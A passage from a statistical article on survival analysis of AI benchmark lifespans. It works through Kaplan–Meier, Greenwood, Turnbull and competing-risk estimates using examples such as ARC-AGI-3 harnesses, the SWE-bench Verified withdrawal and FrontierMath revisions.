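| 39 | MMLU ends | 3 | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0.03–0.52 |
| 42 | MATH ends | 2 | 1/2 | 0.11 | 0.01–0.39 |
| 73 | ARC-AGI-1 ends | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The curve first drops below one half at 24 months, so that is the estimated median. As fewer benchmarks remain at risk, each event lowers the curve by a larger proportion. The event for ARC-AGI-3 at 6 months lowers it by a tenth, and the one for MATH at 42 months halves it because only two benchmarks are left. Each estimate in the tail of the curve is based on only one or two benchmarks.

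### How wide the uncertainty is

The intervals in the last column come from Greenwood's formula, the standard estimate of the variance of a Kaplan–Meier curve. Its derivation starts from the logarithm of the curve, because that turns the product into a sum. Each surviving share *p* is a proportion out of *n* cases, with variance *p(1 − p)/n*. A linear approximation then gives log *p* a variance of about *(1 − p)/(np)*, which equals *d/(n(n − d))*. Adding these terms and converting back from logarithms gives

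*Var(Ŝ(t)) ≈ Ŝ(t)² × Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ))*, summing over event ages up to *t*

At 24 months the sum has five terms:

*1/(10×9) + 1/(8×7) + 1/(7×6) + 1/(6×5) + 1/(5×4) = 0.136*

The standard error is therefore 0.45 × √0.136, or 0.17. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.12 to 0.78. At 14 months, the same method gives an upper limit of 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. The table therefore uses intervals calculated on the log(−log *S*) scale, which keeps both limits between 0 and 1.

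The 95% interval for the median covers the ages at which the interval for *S(t)* includes one half. The lower limit for *S(t)* has already fallen to 0.47 at 6 months, and the upper limit is still 0.52 at 39 months. At 42 months the upper limit is 0.39, which rules out one half. The estimated median is 24 months, and its 95% interval therefore runs from 6 to 42 months. Eight of the nine finished lifespans in the table lie in that range.

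The simple interval would run from 16 to 39 months instead. The lower limits from these two standard methods differ by 10 months, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because Greenwood's formula treats the ten lifespans as independent, and a single model can end more than one of them. GPT-6 Astra ended ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 in the same month, so if OpenAI had delayed it until 2027, both lifespans would have been longer or unfinished.

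The choice of benchmarks is a larger problem, and no interval accounts for it. These ten are famous. People remember GSM8K because developers reported it for years, and they remember ARC-AGI-1 partly because models failed on it for so long. A test published in 2021 and solved three weeks later would not be on anyone's list. The median of 24 months describes these ten tests under this rule and gives almost no basis for predicting how long the next benchmark will last.

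More benchmarks would narrow the interval. If every lifespan were complete, it would take about 100 benchmarks to estimate a survival probability near one half to within 10 percentage points either way. Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024), a database from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offers its results for download and might supply some of them. But if the benchmarks were chosen for their fame, even a precise estimate would still not show how long benchmarks in general last.

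### When fewer than half have ended

Sometimes the curve never falls to one half, and then the median has no estimate. The restricted mean is a useful substitute. It is the average lifespan up to a chosen limit *τ*, with longer lifespans counted as exactly *τ*, and it equals the area under the survival curve:

*RMST(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt*

The area under the ten benchmarks' survival curve up to 36 months is the sum of seven rectangles, one for each flat stretch of the curve. The first is 6 months wide and 1 high, the second is 8 months wide and 0.90 high, and so on. The total is 24.6 months, so these benchmarks spend an average of about two of their first three years below the 90% mark. The corresponding variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 32 months.

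The limit needs to fall within the range of the data, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the result. A limit of 72 months would give the single survivor, ARC-AGI-1, a large influence on the result.

The next table compares the estimator with the two shortcuts. The middle column uses all ten benchmarks. The last column uses only what was known at the end of 2023 about the six benchmarks that existed then, so its estimates can be compared with what happened later.

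| Method | Ten benchmarks, November 2026 | Six benchmarks, end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of finished lifespans | 29.4 months | 28.0 months |
| Average with running benchmarks counted as ended when last observed | 27.5 months | 28.0 months |
| Kaplan–Meier median and 95% interval | 24 months (6 to 42) | 39 months (17 to no upper limit) |
| Kaplan–Meier restricted mean, 36-month limit | 24.6 months | 32.2 months |

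The choice of method makes little difference in the November 2026 data because only one lifespan is unfinished. The median of the nine finished lifespans is also 24 months. The two averages are higher mainly because ARC-AGI-1's 73-month lifespan raises them. The fair comparison for an average is the full area under the Kaplan–Meier curve, which is 29.7 months.

At the end of 2023, only GSM8K and MMLU had passed 90%, after 17 and 39 months. HumanEval, MATH and ARC-AGI-1 had not passed it after 29, 33 and 49 months, and GPQA Diamond was one month old. Averaging only the two finished lifetimes gave 28 months, and so did averaging all six as if the unfinished ones had ended then. The six eventually lasted 38.2 months on average, with a median of 36.5. Both shortcuts were therefore about 10 months below the eventual average, while the Kaplan–Meier median of 39 months was only 2.5 months above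 the eventual median.

Some of that accuracy is luck, since two events are too few to estimate a median reliably. Google obtained Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU by sampling 32 answers to each question. With one answer and five worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 83.7%. Under a rule that accepted only the second method, GSM8K would have been the only benchmark to end by December 2023. The curve would not have fallen below 0.8, so it would not have reached the median. The 36-month restricted mean would still have been 32.2 months, reasonably close to the 30.5 months eventually observed for the six benchmarks.

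### One model, two scores and two lifespans

The same problem is much larger for ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

A model plays these games through a harness, software that passes it each game state and sends its actions back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built. For Astra, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can continue working from them.

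On the semi-private games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Reasoning effort doesn't explain the gap, because Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard result at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000.

The ten-benchmark table counts the 99.9% score because its rule accepts any prompting method. Comparing models under equal conditions would mean counting only the Standard result. ARC-AGI-3 would then be right-censored at 6 months, the last date with a labelled Standard score. The recalculated *Ŝ*(*t*) is exactly 0.50 from 24 months until HumanEval ends at 34 months. Any age in that range is a valid median, so the choice of harness can move the median estimate by as much as 10 months. The 36-month restricted mean rises from 24.6 to 26.6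 months.

Other choices produce even earlier endings:

| Task set and setup | First 90% score found | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Public demo games, hand-built harness | 14 April 2026 | 20 days |
| Public games, Schema harness, self-reported | July 2026 | about 4 months |
| Semi-private games, Provider Adapter | 2 September 2026 | 161 days |
| Semi-private games, Standard harness | none by 2 September 2026 | more than 161 days |

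ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the April result, a 95.3% score for a harness with as much human intelligence as possible built into it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema, which has models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. They reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the higher score. In the same month, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 7.78% until 24 July, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16%.

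If anyone can study a game while building a harness, a score on that game is weak evidence of how a model will do on unfamiliar ones. The Decoder reports a test in which a hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness was built for, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. This is a reason to use the semi-private set as the main set, but it doesn't settle which harness to use there.

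ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness compares models through a shared minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its developer intended. Both are worth knowing, so a study should keep a separate record for each instead of mixing them by taking the highest score across both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including The Next Web's own, did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that Sol's scores tripled when the harness retained the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations.

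A 90% threshold is also unusual for ARC-AGI-3 because reaching it requires near-human efficiency as well as correct solutions, whereas 90% on MMLU only requires answering nine in ten questions correctly. Each level's score is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 1. A model that solves every level but takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. To reach 90% with the same efficiency on every level, it can take only about 5% more actions than the baseline.

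### When the crossing falls between two evaluations

The ten-benchmark table treats each date as exact because its event is the publication of a score. If the event is instead the first day a model could have scored 90%, publication dates give only a range. For example, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games was 30.16% on 24 July 2026 and 99.9% on 2 September. OpenAI might have had a model capable of 90% internally at any point between those dates, or earlier.

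A benchmark's lifetime is interval-censored when we know only that a model first reached the threshold score between two dates. The interval is wider when models are tested less often. On TW-Formosa-Bench, a test of everyday life in Taiwan, a model first reached 90% sometime in the 51 days between the question freeze and the leaderboard report, provided no existing model could already score 90% at the freeze.

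A database can narrow these ranges if its maintainers test new models quickly. Epoch AI says in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) that it often adds results on the day a model is released, while some other leaderboards are rarely updated or have no maintainer. It also links each result to the model's release date. Suppose a model comes out in January and an evaluator first tests it in June, when it scores 92%. The first public score dates from June, but a model that could reach 90% had been available since January. A study should state which date it uses.

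A common shortcut is to pick a date inside each interval and run Kaplan–Meier as if that date were exact. *On Window Mean Survival Time With Interval‐Censored Data* tries this with the right-hand end of the interval and with the midpoint, mainly so that existing software can run the analysis. Using the right-hand end can overestimate a lifespan but never underestimate it. Using the midpoint can err in either direction, and it still treats an uncertain date as exact. *Nonparametric Estimation of Transition Intensities in Interval‐Censored Markov Multistate Models Without Loops* warns that filling in missing event dates can bias the results.

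Turnbull's estimator uses the intervals themselves. It finds the survival curve that makes the observed intervals most probable. If benchmark *i* crossed the threshold after age *Lᵢ* and by age *Rᵢ*, it contributes the probability of an event in that interval, so the likelihood of all the data is

*L = ∏ [S(Lᵢ) − S(Rᵢ)]*

Take four invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Last seen below 90% | First seen at 90% or more |
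|---|---|---|
| P | launch | 12 months |
| Q | launch | 12 months |
| R | 6 months | 18 months |
| U | 12 months | 24 months |

Turnbull's method first finds the smallest intervals in which events need to be placed, which here are 6 to 12 months and 12 to 18 months. P could have ended at 3 months, but placing its event between 6 and 12 months fits the data better because probability there also helps to explain R. For the same reason, U's probability goes between 12 and 18 months rather than after 18.

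If the earlier interval has probability *θ*, the later one has probability 1 − *θ*. P and Q each contribute a factor of *θ* to the likelihood, U contributes 1 − *θ*, and R contributes 1 because it covers both intervals. The likelihood is therefore *θ²(1 − θ)*, which is largest at *θ* = 2/3. The estimated survival function is 1 at 6 months, 1/3 at 12 months and 0 at 18 months.

Most real datasets have overlaps too complicated to solve this way, so software updates an estimate repeatedly. Suppose it starts with *θ* = 1/2. P and Q each contribute one event to the earlier interval, and R's event is split in proportion to the current estimate, half to each interval. The earlier interval then holds 2.5 of the 4 events, so the new *θ* is 0.625. In the next round, R adds 0.625 of an event to the earlier interval, and *θ* becomes 0.656. Further rounds approach 2/3. *Statistical methodologies for evaluation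 of the rate of persistence of Ebola virus* uses the same likelihood for survivors in Sierra Leone whose semen tested negative for the virus at one clinic visit but not at the one before.

The data don't show where the curve falls within each interval. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes on the Restricted Mean Survival Time* notes that the estimate exists only at the interval boundaries, although an analyst can draw straight lines between them. Replacing each original interval with its midpoint would give times of 6, 6, 12 and 18 months. Kaplan–Meier on those times gives *Ŝ*(6) = 1/2, even though no benchmark in the data had been seen at 90% by that age, while Turnbull's estimate at 6 months is 1.

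Turnbull's estimator would change little for the ten famous benchmarks. The range for ARC-AGI-2, between ARC Prize's two results, is only one month wide, while the interval for the median runs from 6 to 42 months. The estimator matters most for benchmarks tested twice a year or less.

### Benchmarks that join late

The ten-benchmark calculation also assumes that each test was under observation from launch. That is doubtful for ARC-AGI-1, which appeared in 2019 but received little attention from most language model developers until ARC Prize launched a competition around it in June 2024, when it was 55 months old. If somebody had solved it in 2021, it probably would not be in the table.

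This is late entry, and cancer research has many examples. *Penalized regression for left‐truncated and right‐censored survival data* describes a study that patients can join only after a genomic test, so those who die before the test never appear in the data. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* uses the term immortality bias for the error of counting patients as at risk from diagnosis when nobody in the dataset could have died before joining it.

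Immortality bias makes estimated survival too high. Each benchmark that enters the study late enlarges the early risk sets but cannot add an early event, so the estimated hazard at young ages is too low. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* reaches the same conclusion about the standard Kaplan–Meier curve and corrects it by counting a case in the risk set at age *t* only if it is under active follow-up at that age. Each benchmark then has an entry age and an exit age, and belongs to the risk set only between them.

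Suppose ARC-AGI-1 entered the study 55 months after its launch and the other nine benchmarks entered at launch. Each risk set before 55 months then has one fewer benchmark, so there are nine instead of ten at 6 months and seven instead of eight at 14 months. The survival estimate at 24 months drops from 0.45 to 0.38. The median stays at 24 months because *Ŝ*(17) is now 0.508, just above 0.5.

The corrected curve falls to zero at 42 months because MATH, the only benchmark then in the risk set, ends at that age. ARC-AGI-1 lasted 73 months, but it enters the risk set only at 55 months, and the curve stays at zero because every later estimate is multiplied by that zero. This often happens with late entry in small samples. A study can avoid it by estimating survival only from an age at which several benchmarks are under observation. For example, it could estimate the chance that a benchmark still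 running at 12 months lasts another two years.

The correction also needs an entry date for every benchmark, which is hard to establish when benchmarks are included because they are famous. Most of the other famous benchmarks must also have joined the list some time after launch, and nobody recorded when. A formal inclusion rule makes it possible to recover the date. For example, under the five-report rule of Akhtar and colleagues, a benchmark taken from developers' reports would enter the risk set on the date of its fifth report. If that date came 20 months after launch, the benchmark would count from 20 months onwards and would not affect the survival estimates at 6 or 12 months.

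### When leaving the record is related to the event

Kaplan–Meier assumes that a censored benchmark's remaining life resembles that of the benchmarks still under observation. When Humanity's Last Exam leaves the ten-benchmark record at 10 months, the calculation in effect spreads its share of probability over the eight that remain. This is valid if censoring is unrelated to the coming event, so that benchmarks that leave the record have the same future hazard as benchmarks of the same age that stay. Turnbull's estimator needs a similar assumption about when somebody checks the scores.

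Ending the record on a fixed date, 20 November 2026, usually satisfies this assumption, because the date is unrelated to how hard any benchmark is. But a benchmark's age on that date depends on when it launched, and those still in use tend to be young. If newer benchmarks have shorter lives, the estimate will overstate how long those still in use will last.

An abandoned leaderboard is more worrying. Maintainers may lose interest because the top score has reached 88% and people expect it to pass 90% soon. Censoring that benchmark on the day of its last update removes a case with a high hazard and makes lifespans look longer. Lifespans can also look shorter if developers stop reporting a test because their models make no progress on it, since the record then loses a benchmark that might have lasted for years. When a benchmark is withdrawn over faulty questions, as the coding test SWE-bench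 Verified was, it is also unclear whether a 90% score would still have meant anything.

An analyst can't test this assumption with the data, because it concerns events after observation stopped, but can bound its effect. In the ten-benchmark table, only Humanity's Last Exam had not passed 90% when observation stopped, at 10 months. If it had passed 90% immediately afterward, the curve would reach exactly one half at 17 months and stay there until 24. If it never passes 90%, the curve reaches one half at 24 months and stays there until 34. This one unfinished benchmark means the median could be anywhere from 17 to 34 months, even before allowing for sampling error.

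## Benchmarks withdrawn before they saturate

The ten-benchmark calculation stopped following Humanity's Last Exam at 10 months, but a model could still pass 90% on it later. When a benchmark's makers or main users withdraw it over faulty questions, developers lose their reason to report scores on it, and if a model does reach 90%, the score may reflect bad answer keys or memorised solutions. Withdrawal is a competing event because it ends the benchmark's life and prevents it from saturating in the ordinary sense. Death from heart disease is a competing event in a study of cancer deaths for the same reason.

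### Rates and shares

With two possible endings, the hazard splits into two parts. The cause-specific hazard of saturation is the rate at which benchmarks saturate at a given age, among those that have avoided both endings so far:

*h_sat(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δ, by saturation | T ≥ t) / Δ*, as Δ shrinks to zero

Here *T* is the time to whichever ending comes first. Withdrawal has its own hazard, and the two add up to the overall hazard.

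The cumulative incidence function is the share of all benchmarks that have saturated by age *t*:

*F_sat(t) = P(T ≤ t, by saturation) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h_sat(u) du*

The factor *S(u)* is the chance that a benchmark is still running at age *u*. The usual estimate, the Aalen–Johansen estimator, replaces the integral with a sum over the ages at which benchmarks saturate:

*F̂_sat(t) = Σ Ŝ(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ*

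In this sum *dᵢ* counts saturations only, while *Ŝ* is the Kaplan–Meier curve with both endings counted as events.

The hazard is better for studying what makes benchmarks saturate, such as whether expert-written questions slow saturation. The cumulative incidence is better for planning, for example when a funder wants to know how many of 50 new benchmarks will saturate within three years. The cumulative incidence can change even when the saturation hazard doesn't. If benchmarks saturate at a constant 3% a month and makers withdraw them at 1% a month, 75% eventually saturate. If makers become stricter and withdraw 3% a month, only 50% do, although the saturation hazard is still 3%. Someone who looked only at the shares might wrongly conclude that benchmarks had become harder.

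### The same ten benchmarks, 52.4% or 40%

In an invented group of ten benchmarks, makers withdraw three, at 6, 10 and 16 months. Four saturate, at 8, 12, 14 and 18 months, and three are still running after month 18. The table shows both estimates of the share saturated.

| Month | What happens | Risk set | Share saturated, withdrawals censored | Cumulative incidence of saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
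| 6 | withdrawal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | saturation | 9 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| 10 | withdrawal | 8 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| 12 | saturation | 7 | 0.238 | 0.20 |
| 14 | saturation | 6 | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| 16 | withdrawal | 5 | 0.365 | 0.30 |
| 18 | saturation | 4 | 0.524 | 0.40 |

Treating withdrawals as censored leaves saturation as the only event in the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The estimated share of benchmarks still unsaturated at month 18 is 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.476, so the estimated chance of saturation by then is 52.4%.

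The cumulative incidence is the sum, over the event months, of the chance that a benchmark is still running just before that month times the hazard in that month. At month 8 this is 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. The products at months 12, 14 and 18 are 7/10 × 1/7, 6/10 × 1/6 and 4/10 × 1/4, which also equal 1/10 each, so the total is 40%.

The gap arises because Kaplan–Meier redistributes the withdrawn benchmarks' share of the probability among the remaining benchmarks, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam, while the cumulative incidence leaves that share with the withdrawn ones. Under Kaplan–Meier, the saturation at month 8 therefore counts for 0.111 instead of 0.100, and by month 18 one saturation counts for 0.159.

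So an estimated 52.4% of benchmarks would saturate by month 18 if none were withdrawn, provided the withdrawn ones resembled the rest. With withdrawals, 40% saturate by then. The same method applied to withdrawal, with saturations censored, gives 37%. The 52.4% and 37% can't both be actual shares, because together with the 30% of benchmarks still running they add up to 119%. The cumulative incidences are 40% for saturation and 30% for withdrawal, which add up to 100% with the 30% still running.

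The 40% here can be found by counting four out of ten. The Aalen–Johansen estimator becomes useful when the record ends early for some benchmarks. If an eleventh benchmark was still running when its record ended at 11 months, counting no longer works, and the estimate is 40.3%.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real problem reported in an open-source Python project, using hidden tests to check the fix. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had selected from 1,699 because the descriptions and tests looked fair. Its scores became a standard part of model announcements. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

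The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

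The 59.4% applies to the 138 tasks that a strong model kept failing, so it is little evidence about the other 362. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark.

If those 82 tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But on 7 April, six weeks after the withdrawal, Anthropic (2026) announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9% according to Nuñez's VentureBeat article *Anthropic says Mythos Preview achieves 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified*. At that score, the model failed only 30 or 31 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82.

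Memorisation could explain some of those passes. The tasks come from public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The audit may also have been too harsh, or Mythos Preview may be good at guessing unstated requirements, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

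### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It has longer tasks in several programming languages, 731 of them public. The recommendation lasted five months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation.

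The best score was higher than 70%, the maximum possible if every broken task were unsolvable. Some broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. A high share of broken tasks therefore doesn't by itself show whether scores are too low or too high.

In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a corrected version of the benchmark, with 391 tasks repaired and 89 discarded, leaving 642. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in the coding tool Claude Code, solved 99.4% of them. At least part of the old difficulty came from bad instructions. In one task, the instructions led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the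 original version had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

### One history coded several ways

Researchers disagree about how SWE-bench Verified ended. OpenAI blamed flawed tests and contamination, which would make it a withdrawal. Dan and colleagues write that frontier systems had saturated it and that contamination had become hard to rule out. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) include the move from SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro in a pattern they call "retire-and-replace", in which a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that the top SWE-bench submissions are statistically tied, so if a benchmark ends when it can no longer separate the top systems, the end could have come even earlier.

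The choice also affects the estimated share of benchmarks saturated by 24 months, which was 55% for the ten famous benchmarks. The next table recalculates that share with SWE-bench Verified added. No published study contains these figures.

| Coding of SWE-bench Verified | Its lifespan | Share of the 11 saturated by 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated in April 2026, when a score first passed 90% | 20 months | 60% |
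| Censored in February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it | more than 18 months | 52% |
| Withdrawn in February 2026, as a competing event | 18 months | 49% |

A study could also code SWE-bench Verified as still running, if it defines a benchmark's life as ending only when nobody hosts or reports results. Epoch AI still had a page for the benchmark in November 2026, though with the label "Flawed", so by this definition it had lasted more than 27 months.

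All of these codings are defensible, but they measure different things. The 90% rule marks when scores got high, whether or not they were valid, so April 2026 is the right date for it. A lifetime of 18 months is more useful to a developer who wants to know how long a new coding benchmark will remain trustworthy, though even that may be an overestimate, because the faulty tests were there from the start.

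Researchers also need to specify whose decision counts as a withdrawal. OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified and was one of its main users, so its decision to drop the benchmark plausibly ended the benchmark's life. OpenAI was only a user of SWE-Bench Pro, which got a new version three months after OpenAI dropped it.

### Why withdrawal is not ordinary censoring

Withdrawn benchmarks may well differ from the ones that stay in use, for two reasons that bias lifespans in opposite directions.

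Faulty problems can hold scores down. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If the old version rejected correct answers to all 19, a model that solved every problem would have scored only 62%, and the benchmark could never have reached 90%. Treating the old version as censored would then assume it had the same hazard of saturating as the benchmarks still in use, when its true hazard was zero, so the estimated lifespan would be too short.

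Audits also tend to happen when a benchmark is close to its ceiling. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified when top scores were improving more slowly. Nadgir and colleagues studied CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts. They say these problems would have been difficult to find before accuracy saturated, because weaker agents didn't get far enough to run into them. After they fixed the problems and added new tasks, the best agent scored 100%.

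OpenAI says that stronger models also make flaws easier to detect, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the models that are about to saturate a benchmark also expose its flaws, treating withdrawals as censored makes lifespans look too long, just as censoring abandoned leaderboards can.

The second effect looks stronger in the coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified passed 90% six weeks after its withdrawal, and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro was at 99.4% within three months of OpenAI's retraction. But these are related benchmarks from one field. Models may also have memorised SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the corrected SWE-Bench Pro score is on changed tasks.

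Retirement policies could strengthen the dependence between withdrawal and saturation. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark makers to plan for revision, expansion or retirement once the top models become statistically indistinguishable. This is sensible for running a benchmark, but under such a rule retirement is a sign of saturation or stagnation, so censoring it would discard the event the study is meant to measure.

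### Bounds instead of a guess

As with Humanity's Last Exam, an analyst can calculate the two extremes. The best case for longevity is that no withdrawn benchmark would have saturated by age *t*, and the worst is that each would have done so immediately. The chance of saturation by age *t* without any withdrawals therefore lies between

*F_sat(t)* and *F_sat(t) + F_wd(t)*

where *F_wd* is the cumulative incidence of withdrawal. For the ten invented benchmarks at 18 months, the range is 40% to 70%. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 52.4% is inside it, but nothing in the data makes it more likely than 45% or 65%. The median lifespan is 14 months in the worst case and more than 18 in the best.

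These bounds are wide because makers withdrew three of the ten benchmarks. With only one withdrawal, the bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. For the eleven real benchmarks, an analyst who knew only that OpenAI had withdrawn SWE-bench Verified at 18 months would estimate that between 49% and 60% were saturated by 24 months. Neither range includes sampling error, which would widen it.

Recording scores after a benchmark is withdrawn, for as long as somebody still publishes them, is a better way to narrow the range than extrapolating from the last scores before withdrawal. The later scores should be marked as coming from a benchmark with known faults. SWE-bench Verified shows how far off extrapolation can be. It was gaining about one point a month and needed nine more points to reach 90%, which suggested nine months, but a new model got there in six weeks.

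### Corrected versions

When a benchmark's makers repair it, a study has to decide whether the new version continues the old benchmark's life or starts a new one. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12 across all four tiers, leaving 338, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, 31 of the remaining 43 problems were unchanged.

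Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version but all scored higher. Claude Fable 5 led Tier 4 with 88%, which matches 36 of the tier's 41 private problems. One more correct answer would have put it above 90%, saturating the benchmark on the day it was corrected.

The ten-benchmark table treats both versions of FrontierMath Tier 4 as one benchmark that lasted 14 months. The first version was withdrawn after 11 months, and the second saturated after 3. Counting them separately in the survival curve, with the first censored at 11 months, leaves the median at 24 months but lowers the estimated share of benchmarks that last more than a year from 90% to 82%.

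*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven reasons to stop using a benchmark: saturation, contamination, statistical bias, a high rate of annotation errors, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and semantic drift (a change in what the task or its labels mean). It distinguishes partial deprecation, in which makers update the benchmark and keep its valid parts, from full deprecation. Bias and contamination may need only partial deprecation, while an obsolete task or a failed assumption usually requires full deprecation. For annotation errors, the choice depends on how many there are and how much they matter.

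On these criteria, FrontierMath had a partial deprecation, because the fault was annotation error, Epoch AI could correct most of the affected problems, and the task stayed the same. This favours treating the two versions as one benchmark, but 42% of the problems had errors, which is a large share, and San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They also list saturation as a reason for deprecation, so a study that uses a register of deprecated benchmarks needs each entry's reason as well as its date. The date can also be ambiguous. In their fictional notice for the original SWE-bench, the announcement comes in May 2025 and the deprecation takes effect in November.

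How a benchmark's makers treat old scores can help show whether a revision starts a new lifespan. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. It regraded existing answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored above 10%, then adjusted the affected scores and changed the version number to 1.1.4. The corrected scores remained comparable, so the benchmark doesn't need a new lifespan. For the June revision, Epoch AI kept the old version on a separate page. A study can still treat the two versions as one benchmark, but it should compare scores from the same version. Otherwise the frontier score will jump on the day of the correction without any new model.

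Restarting the clock at every revision can also produce lifespans that mean very little. SWE-Bench Pro V2 was already at 99.4% in the paper that introduced it, so it lasted zero months if counted as a new benchmark, although its tasks had been public for about a year and developers had been working on them throughout. One solution is to give a revised version the original launch date and add it to the risk set at the age the benchmark had reached when it was revised, as with any other late entry. For FrontierMath Tier 4, the first version then covers months 0 to 11 and the second covers months 11 to 14, which gives the same survival curve as a single benchmark that lasted 14 months. A successor built from different tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro, gets its own launch date.

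## When silence at the end of the record is counted as death

OpenAI announced on a known date that it was dropping SWE-benchVerified. Most benchmarks end without an announcement, as researchers gradually stop reporting results on them, so an analyst has to infer the end from the silence after the last result. Near the end of the record, the analyst can't tell whether a benchmark has ended or is only between results, because the next result, if there is one, falls outside the data.

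### The "disbanded" benchmarks of 2021

The largest study of benchmark lifespans runs into this problem. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues took their data from Papers With Code, a public website that linked machine learning papers to their code and kept leaderboards of their results. The 3,765 benchmarks cover 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision. A "lifecycle map" puts each benchmark in one of four classes every year:

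| Class | What the data show for that year |
|---|---|
| New | The benchmark's first result |
| Reporting a record | At least one new best score on an established benchmark |
| No record | An established benchmark with no results, or none that set a record |
| Disbanded | No results in that year or any later one |

A silent year can fall into either of the last two classes, depending on what happens afterwards. If a benchmark had no results in 2017 but one in 2019, the silence was only a pause. If a benchmark went silent in 2021, there was much less time for a later result to show that the silence was a pause.

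Ott and colleagues found very few disbanded benchmarks before 2020, more from 2020 onwards, and the most in 2021. They acknowledge that the data's mid-2022 cutoff probably contributed to the 2021 peak. The definition may also have contributed. If the map keeps a benchmark in the disbanded class for every later year, the class can only grow, so its last year must have the highest count.

### A register in which nothing dies

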